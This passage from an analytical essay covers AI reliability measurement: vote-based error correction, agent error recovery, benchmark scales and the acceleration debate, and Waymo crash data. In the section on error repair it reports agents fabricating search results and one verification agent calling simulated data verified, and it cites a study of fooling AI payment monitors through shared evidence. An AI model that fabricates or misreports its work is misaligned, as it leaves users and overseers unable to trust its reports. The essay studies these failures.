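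For the full run, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. They had tested several models on a sample of moves and calculated which would be cheapest for a 95 percent chance of a perfect run. A small open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have cost less, but its hosting service was less dependable. GPT-4.1 mini cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models, and a more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake. Every move needed at least three replies, so the run took more than 3.1 million model calls. Most moves needed no more than three votes, though one took 18 rounds.

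By the rule of three, MAKER's single perfect run puts its error rate after voting below about 3 in a million at 95 percent confidence, or at least 5.5 nines per move. At exactly that rate, only one full run in twenty would be perfect, so the run doesn't show that MAKER would succeed every time. The low error rate of the individual votes is a stronger reason to expect further successes.

### How a small lead removes most errors

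Suppose each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to one particular wrong answer, and voting stops when either answer leads by k. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, there must be w + k right ones, so that sequence of votes has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every sequence has such a counterpart, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))^k, and the probability that it wins is 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

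Requiring a lead of k votes makes the log-odds of a correct final answer k times those of a single vote. When p is high, it also multiplies the number of nines by roughly k. The table shows the effect for a model that is right 99 percent of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Error rate per step after voting | Average votes per step | Chance of a million steps without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 1 | practically zero |
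| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 2.04 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.06 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 99% |

A lead of three leaves about one error in a million steps, which is too many for a task that long. A lead of four leaves about one in a hundred million but requires a third more votes. A lead of three was enough for MAKER because GPT-4.1 mini was right more than 99 percent of the time. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per vote, that lead gives a 99.9 percent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. The researchers' target of a 95 percent chance required an error rate below about 1 in 270.

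The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. If a model gets 99 percent of steps right, requiring one more vote in the lead allows a task about 99 times as long at the same overall success rate. Without voting, the model's error rate per step would have to be 99 times lower to achieve this.

This works only if the votes are on small steps. If each reply had to contain 1,000 moves, a model with 99 percent accuracy per move would get a whole reply right 0.004 percent of the time, and the right answer would take a very long time to build up a lead. By the researchers' formula, each move would cost about 23,000 times as much as with votes on single moves.

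### The limits of voting

The Tower of Hanoi is unusually well suited to MAKER. The prompt gave the model a strategy with two rules: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disc, move that disc one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A few lines of ordinary code could follow these rules without error. The researchers acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a long plan rather than find one. Most long jobs that people would give to an AI agent don't come with a list of small steps, and working out the steps may be the hard part.

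In a preliminary experiment, the researchers had models split the problem themselves. Some model calls proposed ways to break a multiplication into simpler parts, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts. With enough votes, this method solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. The result is encouraging, but multiplication still has a single right answer that is easy to compare.

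Voting also needs a way to decide when two answers are the same. This is easy in the Tower of Hanoi, where two correct moves are identical, but two correct computer programs or legal summaries almost never are. Another model could group answers that mean the same thing, but it would also make mistakes.

The most serious limit of voting is that it makes failure more likely on steps where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 99.9 percent of the time on every step of a task except one, where it is right 40 percent of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Voting until one answer leads by three votes lowers accuracy on that step to 23 percent, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2 percent.

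If a share c of all steps is like this, the compounding rule applies with c in place of the error rate, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69/c steps however many votes the system takes. In Brooker's example, the building that houses all the servers sets a limit in the same way.

The MAKER paper checked for shared errors before the full run by testing GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves. No move went wrong both times, but 10,000 moves are too few to rule out shared errors. If the model fails on about 1 move in 1,000, the first test would have contained only about ten errors, and none of them repeating is consistent with a repeat rate of up to about a quarter.

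The full run contained some errors that were shared between votes. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but this happened considerably more often when the researchers kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies prevented some of these repeated errors but barely changed the average error rate, because so few replies were affected. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore have seen little reason to discard them.

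The move that took 18 rounds shows how a shared error can arise. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top, but in the sample replies that chose the wrong move, the model read one list in reverse and mistook disc 14 for the top disc, which was actually disc 2. It then moved disc 13 onto that peg. Some of these replies wrote disc 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so MAKER counted them as two different answers. This split the votes for the wrong move and helped the right one win.

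Sinha and colleagues gained much less from combining answers. Larger models kept a running sum for longer, and the researchers considered whether this was because larger models contain more duplicate internal circuits, whose errors average out. They tried to imitate this by combining several parallel outputs, but did not reproduce the larger models' gains. Majority voting also only marginally lengthened the sums that models could do in a single turn, far less than written reasoning did.

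Their result doesn't contradict MAKER's, since a vote on a finished sum comes too late to correct any of the individual additions. But it does suggest that the errors were not simply random. If the wrong totals had been scattered, the right total would have won the vote by appearing more often than any single wrong one. With enough samples, this would usually have happened even if the model was right only a quarter of the time. The small gain means either that the samples shared mistakes or that accuracy fell very quickly beyond a certain length.

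### Finding and repairing errors during a run

Voting is meant to keep errors out of a run, but a system can also find and repair them afterwards. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a three-state model to show how much this could help. In its example, at each step an error-free run has a 3 percent chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of becoming irreparable. Without any recovery, about 11 percent of runs are still repairable after 100 steps, and fewer than half of those are error-free. If a contaminated run also has a 25 percent chance of recovering at each step, about 64 percent of runs are still repairable after 100 steps, and 58 percent of all runs are error-free. These probabilities are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real agents.

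The paper concludes that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on the recovery rate. That is true of the comparison it makes, in which r changes from zero to 25 percent while q and b stay fixed, but not of the model in general. Starting from the 64 percent case, doubling the recovery rate raises survival to 77 percent, but halving the rate at which errors enter raises it to 79 percent, and so does halving the rate at which they become irreparable. Raising the recovery rate helps most when it is low and errors take a while to do permanent damage. If errors usually become irreparable within a step or two, preventing them helps more.

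Measurements that the paper collects from other work suggest that agents often have little ability to recover from errors. In 2,250 desktop sessions where something had already gone wrong, the best agent noticed the problem at most 44 percent of the time. When another study deliberately made tools fail, agents noticed an explicit error message in 91 percent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59 percent. A coding agent using GPT-4 eventually made a successful edit 90.5 percent of the time overall, but 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit, although part of that difference may be because failed edits are more common on hard tasks.

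Asking a model to check its own work is the simplest remedy, but it may not help. Sinha and colleagues told models to recalculate the whole sum before each new addition. Gemma3 models did better in the early turns, but the recalculations filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

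Agents can also notice an error without repairing it. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, some agents noticed that they were repeating themselves and made a new plan, but the plan still relied on the false belief that had caused the repetition. In another case, a verification agent noted that the distances to several gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

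Repeating a failed action can make things worse if the action has effects outside the system. For example, a payment may have gone through even though the request got no reply. In one benchmark that the paper cites, agents that retried after losing a confirmation duplicated the effect in 53 percent of trials. In another, attaching a unique key to every request so that the receiving service could recognise repeats reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. These keys lower b, the chance that an error becomes irreparable, but do not make the agent more accurate.

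### Which checks would have caught which errors

For each of 95 failed runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also records which checks could have detected the error and acted on it in time. A run could have several such checks, and the paper marks one as the most direct. The table gives the main types.

| Check | Share of failed runs it could have caught | Runs where it was the most direct check |
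|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% | 11 |
| Written terms for the task, fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Testing beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 |
| Rule that stops stalled or repetitive runs | 40% | 14 |
| Requiring a source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Software tests and similar automatic tests | 21% | 8 |
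| Saved copies of the agent's state | 1% | 0 |

The best check depends on how the error arose. Fabrications, such as reporting the result of a search the agent never made, started 26 percent of the failures, and the direct remedy was most often to require a source. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled task or a different one. Fixed written terms for the task would presumably have exposed this, but checking the team's work against the instructions it received would have passed a correct answer to the wrong question.

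A saved copy of the agent's state scores so low because it can't detect errors. If something else had found the error, going back to the state just before it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have restarted with the same fault.

These figures are Claude's opinions about what each check could have done, and nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. The figures also don't measure false alarms, because all the runs had failed. A judge that rejected all work would have caught 100 percent of these failures, but it would be useless because it would also block all correct work. Before choosing a check, a developer would need to know how much correct work it blocks.

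Checks, like votes, add less reliability when they tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose two checks each miss 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1 percent of errors get past both, and each check adds one nine. If the second check misses 80 percent of the errors the first one missed, 8 percent get past both, and the second check adds only about a tenth of a nine. Two judges that read the same outdated document are likely to miss mostly the same errors, even if they are different models.

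The paper cites Luca Zanolini's 2026 study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4 percent at the same level of safety.

### Scores for models and scores for systems

GPT-4.1 mini gets roughly three nines per move on the Tower of Hanoi, and MAKER gets at least five and a half with the same model. At three nines, the compounding rule would give the model a 50% horizon of about 700 moves, while MAKER completed more than a million. Both figures are correct, but someone who compared MAKER's score with an older model's unaided score would credit the newer model with an improvement that came from voting. A nine gained from extra votes also differs from one gained from more training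 computation, because the user pays for the votes again on every task.

The surrounding system can also make a score worse. In one part of Who&When, a public collection of failed runs, 26 of the 58 runs ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the test program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's labels attribute 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the one in charge. Anyone who used those labels to compare agents would be measuring a fault in the test program.

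Anyone who publishes a reliability score has to say whether it belongs to a model or to a system with checks. For a system, they should also state how many attempts each answer took, how the system chose between them, which tools and human reviewers it relied on, and whether crashes outside the model counted as failures. Two scores show progress in the model only if these conditions were the same for both.

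## Judging whether progress over time is speeding up

As accuracy nears 100 percent, gains can speed up when counted in nines but slow down when the same results are expressed as accuracy. Neither trend by itself is evidence of whether progress is speeding up, because the choice of scale alone can produce it. To settle the question, an analyst needs either a good reason to prefer one scale or a comparison that gives the same answer on all of them.

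### How one series can slow down, hold steady and grow exponentially

Suppose the error rate on a test halves every six months, starting from 40 percent. The last column of the table treats the accuracy as step accuracy and applies the compounding rule.

| Months | Accuracy | Points gained | Log-odds gained | Nines gained | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | | | | 1.4 |
| 6 | 80% | 20 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 3.1 |
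| 12 | 90% | 10 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 6.6 |
| 18 | 95% | 5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 13.5 |
| 24 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 27 |
| 30 | 98.75% | 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 55 |

The same systems appear to progress differently depending on the measure charted. Accuracy gains shrink toward zero, nines rise in a straight line, log-odds growth slows a little and then settles at a steady rate, and the horizon roughly doubles every six months.

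The same results can show progress slowing on one scale and speeding up on another. If accuracy in four successive years is 90, 94, 97 and 99 percent, the yearly gains shrink from 4 percentage points to 3 and then 2. Measured in nines, the gains grow from 0.22 to 0.30 and then 0.48, and in log-odds they grow from 0.55 to 1.12.

This happens because the scale's curvature adds to the curvature in the data. Let p′ be the speed at which accuracy p rises, and p″ the rate at which that speed changes. On a new scale g(p) that keeps scores in the same order, the speed changes at the rate g′(p) × p″ + g″(p) × (p′)². The first term has the same sign as p″, because g′(p) is positive, but the second comes from the scale's curvature and can outweigh the first. Nines speed up unless accuracy is slowing at a rate of at least (p′)²/(1 − p). When the error rate halves at regular intervals, accuracy slows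 at exactly that rate, and nines rise in a straight line.

When accuracy rises at a steady rate, progress measured in log-odds slows down until accuracy reaches 50 percent and speeds up after that.

Progress is always perfectly steady on some scale. For example, if each score is labeled with the date on which a system first reached it, progress is one year every year. Nobody would use this scale, but it keeps scores in the right order, and a ranking of systems establishes only their order.

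### ARC-AGI-2 from 3 to 95 percent

ARC-AGI-2 is a test of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent in May 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on 12 February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent on 9 July, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0 percent in September. The table gives the average speed of progress between these results, taking 15 May as the date for o3 and 3 September for Astra.

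| Interval | Days | Points per 100 days | Log-odds per 100 days | Nines per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to Gemini 3 Deep Think | 273 | 29.9 | 1.90 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think to GPT-5.6 Sol | 147 | 5.4 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The trend across these four scores depends on the scale used. In percentage points, progress slows from each interval to the next. In nines, it stays roughly level, with the last interval the fastest. In log-odds, it slows sharply and then recovers a little.

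None of the headlines would be reliable, because the test has only 120 puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nine of them and Astra failed six. If Astra had failed one more, progress in its interval would have been the slowest of the three when measured in nines (0.19 per 100 days) instead of the fastest, and progress in log-odds would have slowed throughout. If two equally good systems made 15 errors between them, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 60 percent of the time.

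The scores also come from different set-ups. Deep Think, for example, is a setting in which Gemini spends extra computation on each problem, and Astra's score comes from OpenAI's own table. Four scores give only three speeds, and one of these is an average over the 273 days before Deep Think's result. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points in that time, and the average hides any change in speed along the way. A few faulty items would also limit the number of nines at the top of the range. The series shows how much the scale matters, but it can't show whether progress on these puzzles is speeding up.

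### Comparisons that survive a change of scale

The time systems take to get from one fixed score to another is the same on every scale. Leading systems took 147 days to go from 84.6 to 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and converting both scores into nines does not change that. An analyst can therefore compare two developers by how long each took to cover the same range, but comparing progress across different ranges requires choosing a scale. The climb from 92.5 to 95.0 percent took only 56 days, but whether that was faster progress depends on how far apart those two scores are on the chosen scale.

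Changing the scale also preserves the ratio of the speeds just before and just after a sharp break. Suppose a score rises at speed v just before some date and at 2v just after it. On a new scale g, the speeds are g′(s) × v and g′(s) × 2v, where s is the score on that date. Both speeds have the same factor g′(s) because the score itself doesn't jump at the break, so the ratio is still 2.

This works only if the new scale is smooth at s, the score doesn't jump at the break, and the analyst measures both speeds close to the break. Suppose accuracy rises by one point a month until it reaches 80 percent and by two points a month afterwards. In nines, the ratio of the later speed to the earlier one is 2.2 if the analyst compares the month before the break with the month after. It is 3.5 if each period lasts six months, because nines stretch gains more as accuracy rises. A gradual acceleration has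 no break, so a smooth change of scale can turn it into a straight line.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known claim that AI progress has sped up comes from Epoch AI and uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's overview) into one score for each model, with higher scores for models that do well on the harder benchmarks. A single benchmark is hard to use for long trends because it goes from too hard for every model to too easy within a few months or years.

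*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), a logistic curve that passes through 50 percent when capability equals difficulty. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores rise from very low to very high over a small range of capability. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores, which in the paper were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If the same models score 80 percent on one benchmark and 20 percent on another, the second must be harder.

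The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if the same amount is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is halved and every slope doubled. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to zero and its slope to one, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The paper estimates that leading models gained 0.55 units a year, which is about 13 points a year on the public index.

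Shifting or stretching a scale evenly doesn't change whether progress is speeding up, because it multiplies every speed by the same factor. But the freedom to rescale means that a score has no meaning of its own. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to supply one by tying the difficulty of tasks to the time people need for them. This still requires choosing between minutes and the logarithm of minutes, and that choice affects the curvature.

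The key assumption is the logistic curve. Rearranging the formula gives ln(score/(1 − score)) = α(C − D), so on any one benchmark the index treats equal gains in log-odds as equal gains in capability. With a slope of one, rises from 50 to 88 percent and from 88 to 98 percent each count as about two units. A different curve would give different values. On ARC-AGI-2, the gain from o3 to Deep Think was 4.2 times as large in log-odds as the gain from Deep Think to Astra, but only 1.6 times as large in nines.

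Ho and colleagues give a reasonable defence of their choice. They expect scores to rise roughly in line with capability in the middle of a benchmark's range and to level off at both ends, and they note that scores tend to follow S-shaped curves over time and as developers use more computation. They also report that the capability of leading models rose in a straight line, even though the method uses no dates. The straight line is partly to be expected, because if scores on each benchmark follow a logistic curve over time, a formula that assumes a logistic curve will turn them into a straight line.

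The same progress looks exponential when measured by METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the formula e^(3.69C − 4.58) predicts a model's time horizon fairly well from its capability C. A steady gain of 0.55 units of C a year therefore multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 every year. People who disagree about whether AI progress is linear or exponential may be looking at the same models.

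The index does allow comparisons of how long it took to cover the same range of scores. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the best score took 233 days to rise from 140 to 150. It first passed 140 on 17 December 2024, with OpenAI's o1, and reached 150 on 7 August 2025, with GPT-5. Chinese developers took 314 days, from 28 May 2025, when an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 passed 140, to 7 April 2026, when GLM-5.1 passed 150. The original R1 had missed 140 by only 0.3 points in January 2025, and counting from its release would give 442 days. Chinese developers were slower by either count, and this would still hold on any other scale that kept the models in the same order.

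### Did the index speed up in April 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose by 8.3 points a year up to April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85. The analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, but only the 17 that set a record when they came out determine the trend. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date, tried 5,000 dates, and kept the best fit, 8 April 2024.

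Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used criteria that penalise the extra parameters. When it resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines beat one 90 percent of the time on one criterion and about 80 percent of the time on a stricter one. This is decent evidence of a bend on this scale, but the bend's size and date are much less certain. The 90 percent interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date from March 2023 to August 2024.

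If the break was sharp, the ratio of 1.85 does not depend on the logistic curve, since any smooth rescaling would leave it unchanged at the break. In that case, a sceptic can't dismiss Epoch AI's result just by saying that the index has an arbitrary scale.

But the evidence for one sharp break is weak. If the index and METR's time horizon were both smooth rescalings of one underlying ability, a sharp break should appear in both at the same date. With time horizons on a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the new rate of progress to the old should also be the same. Epoch AI found that growth in time horizons sped up in October 2024, six months after the break in the index, with a ratio of 1.4. It calls the two results consistent, and with so few record-setting models the difference could be chance. The results support some change in 2024 more strongly than they support a sharp break.

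Epoch AI's later work also weakens the case for applying the ratio test. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted results over the following six months. On three of four measures, the best fit was separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast, but they also started with a one-off jump. Several smooth curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. In describing the index, Epoch AI also acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

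In the September 2026 data, reasoning models gain 14 points a year and other models gain 6. The line for reasoning models was also nearly five points higher on the day the first of them came out. This jump puts the two groups on parts of the scale that hardly overlap. The record-setting models without reasoning scored between 126 and 138, and the reasoning models between 137 and 162. The claim that reasoning models improve more than twice as fast therefore depends on whether a point near 150 represents as much progress as a point near 130. The ratio test can't settle this, because there is no single score at which to compare the two speeds. Reasoning models have followed a straight line since September 2024, so the index shows no sign of further acceleration since then.

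### The objection that the benchmarks changed

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the 2024 acceleration may be a product of the benchmarks. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, and most tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which reasoning models are strongest. An index that adds more reasoning tests just as reasoning models arrive will show a larger gain in general capability than a more balanced set of tests would.

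Lewis considers the exact shape of the curve a minor problem on its own. Replacing every model's index score with its rank hardly changes the overall picture, because the correlation between the two is about 0.97. The greater problem is the assumption that all benchmarks have the same logistic shape, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. The method relies on this assumption to distinguish a faster-improving model from a benchmark that separates models more sharply. Without the assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

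Some evidence supports this objection. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Steeper slopes are not a problem if the method estimates them correctly, but the method includes a penalty that discourages extreme values, and without the penalty the newer slopes are about twice as steep. If the method underestimates the newer benchmarks' slopes, it will overstate how much recent models' capability increased for the same rise in scores. If the correct figure is 2 rather than 1.5, the overstatement is about a third. Removing it would still leave an acceleration, but would cut Epoch AI's ratio from 1.85 to about 1.4, on the rough assumption that models made their earlier gains on older benchmarks and their recent gains on newer ones.

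The ratio test also requires a smooth scale, so it would fail if the scale changed suddenly at one score. If points above about 127 on the index represent smaller real gains than points below it, steady progress would produce the kink that Epoch AI found. This could happen if a new group of benchmarks began to determine the index at about that score. Lewis suggests that something similar may have happened to METR's measure, which joins very short software tasks to longer ones. If so, both measures could show the same acceleration because they share a flaw.

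The fourth measure in Epoch AI's 2026 report, WeirdML V2, offers a partial check because it is a single benchmark, so changes in the mix of benchmarks cannot affect it. It showed no acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to unusual test conditions that developers have not trained their models for. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. There was also only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of speed hard to detect. Both explanations are plausible, and the result also fits Lewis's account.

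The three measures that did accelerate are less independent than they look. The index and a mathematics score that Epoch AI built for the report both use logistic curves, and Epoch took the logarithm of METR's time horizons to make their growth roughly linear. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a different kind of scale would also show acceleration. All three also draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. Leading models have probably improved faster at this kind of work since reasoning models arrived, but the evidence that AI progress in general has nearly doubled in speed is much weaker.

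### The case for a slowdown

Psychologists and educational researchers have long asked whether equal differences in test scores mean equal differences in ability. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) applies their methods to two versions of a public language model leaderboard, which have results for 3,792 and 1,543 models on six benchmarks each. Federiakin objects that an average score treats all questions as equally difficult. It can rank models, but a one-point gain does not always represent the same gain in ability. He instead converts each benchmark average into log-odds and extracts the common factor behind them, which he calls latent ability. He argues that equal differences on this scale represent equal differences in ability, though this requires several assumptions about the data.

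Log-odds provide the strongest case for a slowdown on ARC-AGI-2, because they have no ceiling that could cause one. Progress in log-odds fell by more than two thirds, from 1.90 per 100 days before Deep Think's result to 0.61 per 100 days between that result and Astra's. Progress in nines fell only from 0.29 to 0.24 per 100 days. The two scales differ mainly in how much weight they give to early gains. The climb from 3 to 50 percent makes up two thirds of the gain in log-odds before Deep Think's result, but only about a third of the gain in nines. Anyone who thinks that solving the first few puzzles was the hard part therefore has a reason to use log-odds and conclude that progress has slowed.

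Federiakin's argument is a good reason not to trust averages, but it does not establish that log-odds measure ability in equal steps. Lewis makes the same objection to IQ tests, whose designers chose to spread the scores evenly. A latent-ability scale is better than an average for combining tests of different difficulty, but whether progress on it appears to speed up still depends on the curve the analyst assumed.

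Older work on computer vision and other benchmarks also used log-odds, and is now mainly of historical interest. Erdil and Besiroglu's model of ImageNet accuracy included a term that grew by the same amount each year, so they could estimate the average pace of progress over the decade but not whether that pace had changed.

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) found that successive benchmark records brought smaller gains. It covered 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021 and measured each in log-odds, a scale without a ceiling. The size of the typical improvement was roughly proportional to the record's number raised to the power −0.57, so the eighth was about 30 percent as large as the first. Smaller gains per record don't necessarily mean slower progress per year, because developers can set records more often as a field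 grows. If the eighth improvement took only 30 percent as long as the first, progress per year was the same.

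## Working out what each further nine costs

A count of nines measures how reliable a system is, but not how much work the next nine will take. If every nine takes the same amount of work, a developer whose system has two nines can reach four by doubling the total work. If each nine takes ten times as much work as the last, going from two to four takes about a hundred times the work already done.

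### Karpathy's march of nines

The best-known claim about how much work each nine takes comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the development of driverless cars a march of nines and said that "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine. He recalled that Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years, which would mean that errors halved every six to nine months. He used this to explain why an early Waymo car could give him a perfect ride around 2014 while driverless cars were still unfinished more than ten years later.

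The Technium reports Karpathy's rule as folklore among engineers, along with a less optimistic rule that each nine takes ten times as much time and money as the one before. Kelly estimates that Waymo has spent about $25 billion and will need another $25 billion and at least a decade before its cars can drive without human help. That estimate would fit Karpathy's rule only if Waymo still needed as many nines as it has already gained. Under the tenfold rule, even one more nine would cost about nine times everything spent so far.

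Either rule could be true, depending on how failures are spread among their causes. Suppose engineers always fix the most common remaining cause. If each cause is half as common as the one before, every fix halves the errors, and each nine takes three or four fixes. But there may be many more rare causes. If the tenth cause is a hundredth as common as the first, and the hundredth is a ten-thousandth as common, removing 90 percent of the original errors takes about 6 fixes, removing 99 percent takes about 60, and removing 99.9 percent takes about 600. Karpathy's description of many separate pockets of behaviour that need patching is consistent with both patterns.

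Testing is separate from engineering, and by the rule of three the amount needed does grow tenfold with each nine. Karpathy's rule can therefore hold for the engineering but not for the testing needed to demonstrate reliability, although a company with many cars already on the road can collect test miles cheaply.

Karpathy expects the same march in software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. Patel objected that much of the work on driverless cars went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. He suggested that moving a model into a new job might therefore be more like taking a driverless car to a new city. Karpathy was not fully persuaded, because language models still have many gaps. Patel's objection is about how many nines a system starts with, so it could be right even if each further nine takes the same amount of work.

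### What driverless-car records show

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the longest public record. It reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates a rate of 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. Waymo's rate is 82 percent lower, a gain of 0.75 of a nine. Counted per mile, human drivers already have 5.4 nines and Waymo has 6.2, so the record starts well after the early nines that Karpathy had in mind.

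An independent study found a similar reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68 percent. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even scrapes that a private driver would ignore. The researchers therefore read the reports from all operators and judged that only 22 percent of 736 crashes would normally have reached the police.

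Waymo's lead over human drivers is larger when measured by insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. The lead therefore ranges from 0.5 to 1.1 nines, depending on what counts as a failure.

An analyst testing Karpathy's claim would check whether the lead grows over time. The table combines Waymo's own updates with two earlier results. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites the figure for 7.1 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the one for 56 million.

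| Driverless miles | Reduction in injury crashes | Lead in nines | Reduction in serious-injury crashes | Lead in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% | 0.70 | | |
| 56 million | | | 85% | 0.82 |
| 170 million | 82% | 0.74 | 92% | 1.10 |
| 220 million | 82% | 0.74 | 94% | 1.22 |
| 271 million | 82% | 0.75 | 95% | 1.29 |

Waymo's lead over human drivers in injury crashes has hardly changed. The rows are cumulative, which could hide a recent improvement, but subtracting the row for 170 million miles from the row for 271 million isolates the 100 million miles driven in the first half of 2026. If the human crash rate was the same throughout, Waymo's reduction over those miles was 81 to 83 percent. At the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, Waymo's crash rate over those six months should have been far below its earlier average.

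Waymo's lead over human drivers in serious-injury crashes appears to have grown by almost half a nine, but its percentages imply only three such crashes in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 percent, which includes the reduction at 56 million miles.

None of this refutes Karpathy, because a crash rate can stay flat while the company works on something else. Waymo spent these years expanding, and its June 2026 update included Atlanta for the first time. The company may have kept its crash rate steady while driving in harder places.

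Waymo's injury crash rate also has a floor, as a benchmark's error rate does when some items are faulty, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Of its roughly 182 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, and other drivers probably caused most of these. *Rise of the machines*, the abstract of the IIHS study, reports that Waymo's rate of running into the car ahead was 91 percent below the human rate, while its rate of being hit from behind was only 40 percent lower. Among the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all companies, Jang found that the driverless car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times it was hit. If Waymo eliminated every injury crash except those 88, its reduction would be 91 percent, or 1.1 nines. In collisions at intersections, where its own driving presumably matters more, its reduction is already 1.4 nines, with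 15 injury crashes against an expected 404.

An older data series measures the driving software more directly but is less reliable. California requires companies to report disengagements, cases in which a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) shows Waymo's test cars improving from 5,600 miles per disengagement to 11,000 by 2018, and Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021) gives a figure of 29,945 for 2020. The overall gain is 0.73 nines in about three years, roughly half of Karpathy's pace or a little more.

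Waymo's disengagement rate then nearly quadrupled in 2021 after it introduced a new vehicle, a loss of 0.58 nines, according to a news report reposted on Techyes. Another company, Nuro, fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, according to Consumer Watchdog's account of the official data. A company that moves its tests to harder roads will look worse on this measure even if its software has improved. Teams also differ in what they report, according to Robohub.

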